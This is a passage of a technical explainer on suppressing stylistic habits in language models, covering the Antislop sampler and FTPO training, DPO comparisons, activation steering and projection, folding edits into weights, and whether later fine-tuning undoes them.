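Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, so a min-p filter set at 10% discards it. The sampler therefore keeps "Tapestry" and ignores the violation from then on. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

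The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, by 69% with a list of 1,000 items and by 96% with 8,000, although Paech and colleagues call these worst cases. It also doesn't change the weights, so the habit returns when someone runs the model without the sampler. FTPO uses the sampler's corrections to change the weights instead.

### What one training example contains

Each time the sampler goes back, it can record a training example. One example from the paper has three parts:

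- the prompt and the story so far, ending "Once upon a time, Princess"
- the rejected token, "Elara"
- the accepted tokens, "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", which are alternatives that passed the min-p filter

The story stops there, so the model isn't trained on any continuation. By default, Antislop discards examples with fewer than four accepted tokens. It also drops some examples of the most frequent violations, which would otherwise dominate the training.

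The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, has three terms. The preference term encourages each accepted token $c$ to beat the rejected token $r$ by a margin $m$. With $y$ for a token's logit,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,\text{softplus}\big((m-\Delta_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r$$

Here $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1+e^x)$, which is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and close to zero when $x$ is very negative, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it bends. The weight $w_c$ is $(m-\Delta_c)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1. Once an accepted token leads by the full margin $m$ (2 by default), its weight is zero and training stops increasing its lead.

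The target term limits how far the rejected and accepted tokens, together called $T$, can move from their logits in a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau_{\text{target}},\ 0\big)^2$$

Movements smaller than $\tau_{\text{target}}$, 0.5 by default, cost nothing. The non-target term covers every other token in the vocabulary, $N$, and has no such allowance:

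$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} (y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}})^2$$

The full loss adds the three together, and the default settings multiply the target term by 0.05 and the non-target term by 0.4:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

### A worked example

Suppose only five tokens could follow "Once upon a time, Princess". The logits below are invented, but they change by amounts similar to the averages that Paech and colleagues measured. "Of" stands for all tokens that are neither rejected nor accepted.

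| Token | Role | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | rejected | 8.0 | 3.5 | 90.5% | 3.9% |
| Nadia | accepted | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5% | 47.5% |
| Freya | accepted | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.7% | 28.8% |
| Isolde | accepted | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| of | other | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Before training, the three accepted names score 3, 3.5 and 4 below "Elara". With $\tau$ set to 1, the preference term is 5.50. The other two terms are zero because training has not changed anything yet.

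Afterwards, "Nadia" leads by 2.5 and "Freya" by 2, so both have reached the margin and their weights are zero. "Isolde" leads by only 1.5, so the whole preference term, now 0.97, comes from it. "Elara" has moved by 4.5, which is 4 beyond the free allowance, and each accepted name has moved by 1, which is 0.5 beyond it. The target term is therefore (16 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 4.19, and multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.21. The total loss has fallen from 5.50 to 1.18.

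The word "of" became four times as likely although its logit stayed the same, because the total that the softmax divides by shrank when the logit of "Elara" fell. A penalty on changes in probability would therefore have pushed the logit of "of" down. FTPO penalises changes in logits to avoid this.

The non-target term averages over the whole vocabulary. If every unrelated token moved by 1, it would add 0.4 to the loss, almost twice what the target term adds in the example. But in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single unrelated token could move by 10 and add only 0.0004. The term therefore penalizes a general drift much more than a large change to one word. It also applies only at the end of each training example. The same weights produce every other token the model writes, but the loss does not measure changes at other positions.

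Paech and colleagues tested two of these safeguards by weakening them on Gemma 3 12B, whose writing scored 67.8 out of 100 before training. After training with the default settings, it scored 67.9 and used listed items 84.5% less often. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in practice stops training from switching off, increased that reduction to 98.2% but lowered the score to 19.6, as the output degenerated into repetitions of single words. Removing the target term lowered the score to 39.7. They did not report the same test for the non-target term.

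### Why DPO moves more

Direct preference optimisation normally compares whole answers. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists departures from the copy. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

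When DPO compares two 300-word stories, one about Elara and one about Nadia, any identical opening cancels out, but every token from the first difference onwards affects the loss. This includes words that appear in both stories, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing sentence length, punctuation or plot as well as the name. The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so the chosen one can become less likely too, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Boggia first tried whole-answer DPO against emphatic corrections, but found that it failed to generalise and switched to supervised fine-tuning on plain answers.

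The DPO models in the Antislop experiments had an easier task, because Paech and colleagues trained them on the same single-token pairs as FTPO. Their comparison therefore tests the two losses, and doesn't show how whole-answer DPO would do. With one token on each side, DPO's loss simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[(y_c - y_r) - (y_c^{\text{ref}} - y_r^{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two logits, so it doesn't constrain the rest of the vocabulary. It also has no margin at which to stop widening that gap. In the worked example, the logit for "Nadia" went from 3 below the logit for "Elara" to 2.5 above it, a change of 5.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, DPO would still be widening the gap about 73% as hard as at the start.

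Other researchers are also trying to make preference training more selective, although none of the methods described here targets a stylistic habit. *TokenRatio* (2026), which optimises preferences at the level of tokens, describes an earlier variant of DPO, TIS-DPO, that gives each token its own weight because some tokens matter more to a preference than others. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removes common tokens from the preference score but leaves them in the text the model reads. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies token-level training to language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language.

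### Does it remove 90%?

Paech and colleagues measured suppression, the fall in the frequency of listed items, on 1,000 stories, using prompts they had kept out of training from the same Reddit collection. GPT-5 judged writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens written over many turns. The diversity score combines several measures of varied vocabulary, with the original model set at 100.

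| Model and method | List size | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| Gemma, FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| Gemma, FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| Gemma, FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
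| Gemma, DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma, DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| Gemma, DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, original | – | 0% | 72.9 | 56.0 | 100 | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| Mistral, FTPO | 1,000 | 89.5% | 74.6 | 58.4 | 102.1 | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | – | 0% | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100 | 80.1% | 92.9% |
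| Llama, FTPO | 1,000 | 66.4% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 99.7 | 79.9% | 92.3% |

The 90% claim holds for Gemma with the two smaller lists, and Mistral comes very close. It does not hold for Llama or for Gemma with 8,000 items, and the average across the five FTPO models is 84%. Llama was prone to repetition and other damage during this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which probably explains why suppression was much weaker. Llama was also by far the largest of the three models, so the Gemma result may not hold for larger models.

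The claim that FTPO maintains other abilities is mostly right. Short stories kept their quality in all five cases. But with the 2,000-item list, Gemma lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories, while the 8,000-item version lost nothing on either. The experiments don't show whether the smaller list did more damage or whether scores vary from one training run to the next.

DPO did worse than FTPO on almost every measure, and its writing got worse as the list grew. With 8,000 items, FTPO suppressed only two points more than DPO, but its writing scored 13 points higher. Raising $\beta$ can limit DPO's quality loss, but DPO then suppresses less than FTPO. In a separate test with 1,000 items, DPO with $\beta$ raised to 1.0 lost less than 1% in quality and suppressed 74.7% of listed items, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

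The sampler suppressed everything on the list, and GPT-5 scored its stories slightly higher than the original model's. Token banning was by far the worst method, and quality fell to 28 with 8,000 banned items. The MMLU and GSM8K comparisons cover only the trained models, but a related experiment suggests that hard bans can damage reasoning too. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Antislop, tested a rule that stops a model from repeating any sequence of tokens of a given length. The rule lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by more than ten points on both tests. It blocks all repetition instead of a fixed list of phrases, so token banning may not cause a loss of the same size.

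Language models judged the writing in the Antislop experiments, and Paech and colleagues ask others to repeat the evaluation with human raters. A second test on 96 prompts from another collection gave similar results. Both tests used creative writing prompts, so the method's effect on emails, essays or technical answers is still unknown.

Suppression of 90% doesn't mean that the model uses each phrase at the human rate. If every phrase fell by 90%, "shimmered" would go from 2,882 times the human rate to 288 times, and a phrase used at 6.3 times the human rate would fall to 0.63 times, which is too low. The suppression figure combines the whole list, so it can hide both problems.

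### What a phrase list cannot catch

The automatic list contains words and short phrases, so it misses constructions like "It's not X, it's Y", where the words change every time. The sampler can find these with regular expressions, which are templates for matching text. Paech and colleagues wrote five for this family of constructions, and the sampler used them to reduce the rate in Qwen3 4B's output to zero.

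But that zero comes from the same kind of template that did the blocking. All five templates look for "not", a contraction such as "isn't", or "no longer", so none would match "It was never about the money. It was about trust." They can also catch harmless sentences. One looks for a negation followed by a new sentence that begins with words such as "It is", so it would match "The shop isn't open. It is Sunday."

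This test used the sampler, and the published FTPO settings switched the templates off. Training against the construction would probably be harder than training against "Elara", because FTPO rejects only the first token of a match. For the construction, that token is usually part of a word like "isn't", which usually appears for ordinary reasons. Even "voice barely above a whisper" has this problem, because the model learns to avoid "voice" at that point in the story, although the sentence could have continued from that word in many other ways.

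A list also fails when the model starts to overuse a word that isn't on it. Antislop can profile the model again after the first round of bans and add any newly common items, but the published settings add none at that stage. The suppression scores count only the original list, so they would not fall if "glimmered" replaced "shimmered". Paech and colleagues compared the most overused words and phrases of different models, and the FTPO version of Gemma was the closest to human authors. This suggests that equally typical habits didn't simply replace the old ones, but the comparison uses how the words rank, not how often the model writes them.

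### An outside test

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, included an FTPO-trained Gemma 3 27B among 20 models. They gave each model five pictures or words to work into a story, generated about 200 stories per model and method, and measured how likely it was that two randomly chosen characters shared a name:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

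Here $c_i$ is the number of characters with name $i$ and $N$ is the total number of named characters. The measure does not use a list of names, so a new favourite name counts as much as an old one.

The ordinary Gemma 3 27B scored 0.091 and the FTPO version 0.044. The score roughly halved, but it depends on the square of each name's share, so a 30% fall in every share would be enough to do this. "Elara", which the ordinary model used for 42 characters, dropped out of the top three. "Tiber" remained the most common name but fell from 68 characters to 47, and "Flora" entered the top three with 15. When the researchers told the FTPO model to avoid its 20 most common names, it named 51 characters "Fitzwilliam".

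This is only a partial replication. The model was larger than the Gemma in the Antislop paper, each figure comes from a single run, and only 40% of the stories were in English. "Tiber" may never have been on the list, because the stories that produced the list came from quite different prompts.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues looked at the first four words of sentences and found that the FTPO model used its most common English openings about half as often as the ordinary model did, but the most common Spanish opening did not change. For names, changing how the model generated its stories worked better than training. The researchers had the ordinary Gemma write each story with placeholders and then suggest five sets of names, and a program rejected sets containing names that the model used too often. Gemma's score fell to 0.004. Across models, the placeholders and suggestions alone cut the score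 by 89% on average, and keeping count of the names brought the reduction to 95%.

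## How do activation-level methods suppress a style, and when do they become weight edits?

Task arithmetic and FTPO produce a permanently altered model. Activation steering instead shifts the model's activations as it generates text, without changing the weights. A developer can change the strength of the shift from one reply to the next, or set it to zero to get the original model back. Developers can also build certain shifts into the weights, which turns steering into a weight edit.

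### Building a steering vector

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list initially represents the token itself, and each layer adds its result to it. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a developer adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set out what has become a standard way of building one, and presented it at the ACL conference in 2024. They steered Meta's Llama 2 chat models towards or away from behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination:

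1. Write pairs of texts that are alike except for the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the two texts in a pair differed only in the final answer letter.
2. Run the model on every text and record its activations $a_L$ at layer $L$, at the position of the answer letter.
3. In each pair, subtract the activations without the behaviour from the activations with it, then average over all the pairs. With $p$ for the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ for the two answers and $D$ for the set of pairs,

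$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

4. While the model writes, add the vector to the residual stream $h$ at every token after the user's prompt. A negative strength $k$ suppresses the behaviour:

$$h' = h + k\,v$$

An earlier method, activation addition, used the difference between two prompts and did not work consistently across behaviours. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise, but, as with weight vectors, the average still includes anything else that differs consistently between the two sides.

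Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, which average (4, 5) in texts with a style and (1, 1) in plain texts. The steering vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The product $r\cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along that direction. It is 6.4 for the average text with the style and 1.4 for the average plain text.

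Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The layer-13 vector also worked when they applied it at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then.

In the larger model, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.78. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

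Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strength because large values made the text worse. They describe the effect on general knowledge as minor. On a two-choice version of MMLU, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Adding a vector raised this slightly for five of the seven behaviours, but subtracting one lowered it for six of them, by 0.02 to 0.06. The decreases are more relevant here because suppressing a habit means subtracting its vector.

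### Which styles respond to steering?

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing preferences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for answers with and without a preference and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer. They then searched two layers and a range of strengths for the setting that expressed the preference most while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100.

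In both models, the ten most steerable preferences included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for styles that models already tend to use and that affect the whole text. A stylistic habit is by definition something the model already tends to use, but a habit that consists of a single phrase, such as "voice barely above a whisper", doesn't affect the whole text.

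Vectors often worked less well outside the setting that produced them. Subbiah and colleagues built and tuned theirs on short general questions, then used them for emails and summaries. Many preferences became much weaker, especially in summaries, while tweet style became stronger. A different language model judged the new tasks on a different scale, so some of the change may come from the judging. Still, a vector tuned on essays may not have the same effect on emails.

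Combining two vectors lowered average expression of the preferences by 16 to 40 points out of 100 compared with using each vector alone, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors, most methods produced no measurable expression. Scaling all the vectors to the same length before averaging them kept the text coherent, but the preferences were still expressed less strongly.

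These experiments relied on language models as judges, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate text from a version of Llama 3 steered towards six emotions. At strengths of about 0.15, on a range from 0 to 0.35, readers noticed the intended emotion and could still follow the text. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise. Human and automatic ratings of quality usually agreed, with an average correlation of 0.776, but individual correlations were as low as 0.157.

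### Making a model less wordy

Reducing wordiness is closer to removing a habit, because the aim is to get less of something. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) reports that a single vector shortened written reasoning by up to 67% on two sets of maths problems without loss of accuracy.

Bhandari and Wade (2026) shortened answers much less in *Steering Under Compression*. They built vectors from wordy and terse answers to the same prompts and applied them to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering toward longer answers increased length gradually, but steering toward shorter ones cut length by only 12 to 30%, depending on the model, before it failed abruptly and the models returned empty replies. They measured length on only about ten prompts at each steering strength, so the exact breaking points are uncertain. The 67% is also a best case, and the models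 behind it include some trained to reason at length, which may have more to cut.

An abrupt failure is a serious problem for style editing because reaching a rate ratio of 1 requires a strength that reduces the habit enough and leaves the text sound. For some habits, there may be no such strength.

Bhandari and Wade also found that MMLU, a common check, can miss the damage. They steered only the newest token at each step. MMLU takes its answer from a single step, so the vector acted only once, and the score stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They therefore switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its working and the vector acts at every step.

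*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is more pessimistic about steering in general. Averaged over all its trials, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for text from prompted models. It found steering effective for personality traits but destructive for precise formatting. That fits poorly with Subbiah and colleagues' success with bullet points, though they discarded any setting that made the text incoherent. The results may depend largely on how carefully each steering strength is tuned.

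### One direction or several?

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) represents a user's whole writing style as one vector. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) argue that one vector is not enough. They had a model rewrite an author's text so that only one aspect changed, such as tone, perspective, structure or figurative language, and built a vector for each aspect. The vectors overlapped heavily but conflicted in places, so a plain average cancelled some of the differences that made the style distinctive. A method that gave more weight to large and consistent components matched authors' styles better than two single-vector methods on both of their short-text datasets.

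Tran and colleagues also found that no fixed steering strength suited every text. A strength that barely affected the output for some inputs made it degenerate for others, so for each input their system searches for a strength that steers strongly but leaves the text intact. This suits imitating an author. To reduce a habit, the search would have to stop once the habit fell to its normal rate.

To suppress "not X, but Y", Boggia suggests taking the average difference in activations between emphatic sentences and plain paraphrases, then subtracting that direction at an adjustable strength. Boggia presents this as possible in principle and warns that the direction may also carry behaviour worth keeping. The results on tone and length make the idea plausible, but they don't show that it would work on a single construction.

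### Removing a direction by projection

Subtracting a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the style is present. Projection removes only as much of the direction as it finds:

$$h' = h - r\,(r\cdot h)$$

Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier example and an activation $h = (2, 1)$. The amount along the direction is

$$r\cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

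so projection subtracts $2r = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves

$$h' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new activation has nothing left along $r$, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from every activation would have given the same answer here, but it fails for a token with the activation (1, −0.5), whose component along the direction is only 0.2. Projection removes that component and gives (0.88, −0.66). The fixed subtraction gives (−0.2, −2.1), whose component is −1.8, so it pushes a token with hardly any of the style far to the opposite side.

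Projection can overshoot as well. Plain texts in the example average 1.4 along $r$, not 0, so removing the whole component takes the model below the level of ordinary prose. A developer can remove just a fraction $k$ of it:

$$h' = h - k\,r\,(r\cdot h)$$

With $k = 0.3$, an activation of 2 falls to 1.4, but one of 6.4 falls only to 4.48, which is still far above normal, so a single value of $k$ does not suit both. Even when the activation is normal, the model may still use the phrase at an abnormal rate, so the developer has to count the phrase in the finished text.

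### From activations to weights

Projection is a linear operation, so a developer can carry it out on the weights in advance. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, set out the derivation. Suppose part of a layer computes some numbers $z$ and writes $Wz$ to the residual stream. Projecting what it writes gives

$$Wz - r\,r^{\top}Wz = (I - r\,r^{\top})\,W\,z$$

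Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $r\,r^{\top}$ is the matrix that picks out the component along $r$. Replacing $W$ with $(I - r\,r^{\top})W$ therefore has the same effect as projecting the output each time. In the example,

$$I - r\,r^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), as before.

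The weight edit matches the activation-level projection only if the developer edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These are the table that turns tokens into their initial numbers and two output matrices in each layer, one for the attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and one for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Any constants that these parts add need the same projection. A matrix left unedited can write the direction back into the stream. The match also requires the projection to remove the same direction at every layer. Projecting at only one layer removes what all the earlier layers wrote along that direction, which editing that layer's own matrices could not do.

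The edit can be written as a rank-1 LoRA adapter that needs no training. With $B = -r$ and $A = r^{\top}W$, the new matrix is $W + k\,BA$. Setting $k = 1$ removes the direction completely, and $k = 0.3$ removes 30% of it.

Adding a fixed vector corresponds to a simpler change. Many layers compute $Wx + b$, where the bias $b$ is a learned constant. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out, adding a steering vector to the output just changes that constant:

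$$Wx + b + k\,v = Wx + (b + k\,v)$$

Alex Turner, a co-author of the contrastive activation addition paper, likewise wrote that the method modifies "one of the model's bias terms" and adds no computation at inference. A bias can hold a constant offset, but a weight matrix can't, because no matrix gives the same output for every input. Glass and colleagues' claim that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights is therefore true only of the matrices. Llama models have no biases where the offset is applied, so a developer would have to add them. A permanent bias would also act on the user's prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after it.

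More flexible corrections can also be built into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) uses a correction that is a matrix times the activation plus a constant. This correction varies with the text but still folds exactly into the existing weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to edit individual components of the attention and feed-forward layers. Steering that switches on only when a classifier flags the text has no equivalent weight edit, and neither does the kind of nonlinear adapter that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* describes. Both need extra components while the model runs.

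Moving a shift into the weights reduces the compute needed to run it but does not make it safer. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They measured how strongly each model favoured a target concept and how well it could still produce a valid answer. With all three methods, preference for the concept grew steadily at low strengths and then levelled off, while the ability to give a valid answer was highest near zero and declined in both directions. They propose that strong edits push activations outside the region the model learned to handle in training. Their curves fit this explanation well, but it remains a hypothesis. The concepts they tested included power-seeking and psychopathy, not habits of wording.

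### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extends steering to the training process. Given a trait's name and description, an automated system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference between the model's activations in the two sets of responses. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further tests on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

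To test the vectors, researchers fine-tuned models on data that produced unwanted traits. Some of the data looked unrelated to those traits. For example, training on wrong answers to maths questions made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

They first tried steering after training, by subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model wrote. This reversed the change in personality but also made the model "less intelligent", with lower MMLU scores. In Perin and colleagues' tests, activation steering against the same traits lowered arithmetic accuracy by at most about four points, but their models had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning.

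The second approach, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during training. This can keep training from building the trait into the weights. Suppose a model's answers lie at 1 along the direction for a trait and the training answers lie at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the researchers add the 4 themselves, the model already matches the training answers on this trait, so the weights need little change to fit it. When the researchers remove the vector afterwards, the model returns to about 1.

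Anthropic found that preventative steering limited the traits with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores. That doesn't rule out damage elsewhere, because MMLU is a narrow test, as the collapses in arithmetic under some contrastive weight vectors showed. Steering too strongly can also over-correct. In the example, adding 6 instead of 4 would put the model at 7, so training would push the weights to contribute −2. Removing the vector would then leave the model at −1, with less of the trait than before training.

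The same vectors can help find the training data responsible for a trait. The researchers estimated how far each sample would push a model towards a trait, then trained models on the samples with the highest and lowest estimates. The high-scoring samples strengthened the trait, even after a language model had filtered out the obvious examples. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data for goblins by looking for particular words. A vector might find examples of a construction that has no fixed wording, although Anthropic's experiments dealt with character traits.

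### Does later fine-tuning undo the edit?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, as may companies that download an open model. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering built into the weights survives later fine-tuning. One of their targets was brevity, which they tested in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

They took the difference in activations between prompts with and without a request for a very brief answer. They then amplified that direction, which reverses the sign of the projection edit:

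$$W' = W + k\,r\,r^{\top}W$$

This strengthens whatever a model already writes along the direction, so it can't add brevity that wasn't already there. Using $k = 1$ in every layer broke the models' output in early tests, so Glass and colleagues chose a separate strength for each layer to shorten answers while changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts as little as possible.

Next, they trained all the weights of each edited model, once with supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset and once with RLHF. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

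| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The edit cut the average length by 44%, and the reduction was almost the same after RLHF. Unedited models that went through the same training still averaged 95.9 tokens, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the short answers.

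The average after supervised fine-tuning, 68.6, does not represent any of the models well. The three Llama models' answers stayed as short as they were before fine-tuning or became shorter, Qwen's regained most of their original length, and SOLAR's regained all of it. Glass and colleagues do not report how the same fine-tuning changed the length of unedited models' answers, so it is unclear whether SOLAR lost the effect of the edit or learned to write longer answers from the training data.

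Training left the edit almost entirely intact, reversing at most 0.79% of the change to the weights in any run, including those for a safety-related behaviour that supervised fine-tuning restored more strongly. In the brevity runs, training changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but hardly any of that change opposed the edit. Glass and colleagues infer that when a behaviour returns, the model has found another way to produce it, although they did not trace how.

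This means that inspecting the weights can't show whether the removal of a stylistic habit has lasted. The experiment is an imperfect guide to such removals because it strengthened a direction instead of removing one. Every test prompt also asked for a very brief answer, so the experiment measured how briefly the models wrote on request. Glass and colleagues suggest that the effect fades most when the new training data works against it. If so, a habit would be most likely to return when developers fine-tune the edited model on text full of that habit, such as the output of an older model.

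## When has a habit been corrected too far?

An edit that lasts can still over-correct a habit. The model may use the pattern less often than suits the genre, stop using it where it helps the reader, or fail to produce it when a user asks for it. These problems can occur separately, so a developer has to check for each.

### Rate, usefulness and requests

The size of a cut, such as Antislop's 90% suppression, doesn't show whether a model now uses a habit less often than it should. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) compares an Anthropic model with its predecessor, so the 99% figure doesn't show how either model compares with human writers.

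Removing every "not X, but Y" goes too far, because people also use the construction to correct misunderstandings. Peng and colleagues give the example "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If a user has just said that a faster processor didn't help, this sentence explains why. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it raises an idea only to reject it. If the answer has already ruled out the processor, it repeats the point.

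A model can lose useful corrections even when its overall rate matches the human rate. In the Mandarin study, human writers used the construction 9.4 times per 100,000 characters, and about 6.0 of those uses were useful. Suppose an edit lowers a model's rate to 9.4 but removes useful and unneeded corrections in equal proportion. The useful share stays at 45.9%, the figure Peng and colleagues found across five models. The model then makes 4.3 useful corrections and 5.0 unneeded ones, compared with about 3.1 unneeded ones in the human texts. It makes 28% fewer useful corrections than people do, even though the rate ratio is 1. To keep all 6.0, it would have to use the construction about 1.4 times as often as people do. These figures are rough because the human share comes from only 33 uses.

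The position of corrections in an answer may help a developer see which kind an edit is removing. The median useful correction came about a third of the way through an answer, compared with just past the middle for corrections without any reason in the context and 86% of the way through for redundant ones. A well-aimed edit should therefore remove more corrections from the ends of answers than from the beginnings.

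Automated judges may not notice when useful corrections are lost. Peng and colleagues asked two language models to compare answers containing the full construction with versions that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the full construction 0.632 when the correction was useful and 0.630 when nothing in the context called for it. GPT-6.1 Sol made no measurable distinction either. Human judges are better suited to the task, but they also disagree. Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed in 77 of 100 cases on whether a use was useful, unneeded or defective.

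To test whether models could still use a listed phrase when asked, Paech and colleagues told them to write a 500-word story that used one exactly three times. Their sampler passed this test at a ban strength of 0.4, but a full ban cannot pass because it blocks the phrase.

Whether an edited model still uses a phrase depends on how strongly the request favours it. In the FTPO example above, training lowered the logit of "Elara" by 5.5 relative to that of "Nadia". Suppose a user asks for a story about Elara, and this request puts the logit of her name 10 above that of the nearest alternative. The same shift would leave the name 4.5 ahead, still about 90 times as likely as the alternative. A shift of 12 would put it 2 behind, and the model would usually choose another name.

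An explicit request for a construction is the easiest case for an edited model, since other requests call for one without mentioning it. For example, someone might ask for a translation of Cicero's first speech against Catiline, which contains the line "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." A model edited to avoid this kind of self-correction may drop it from the translation.

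### A target for each genre

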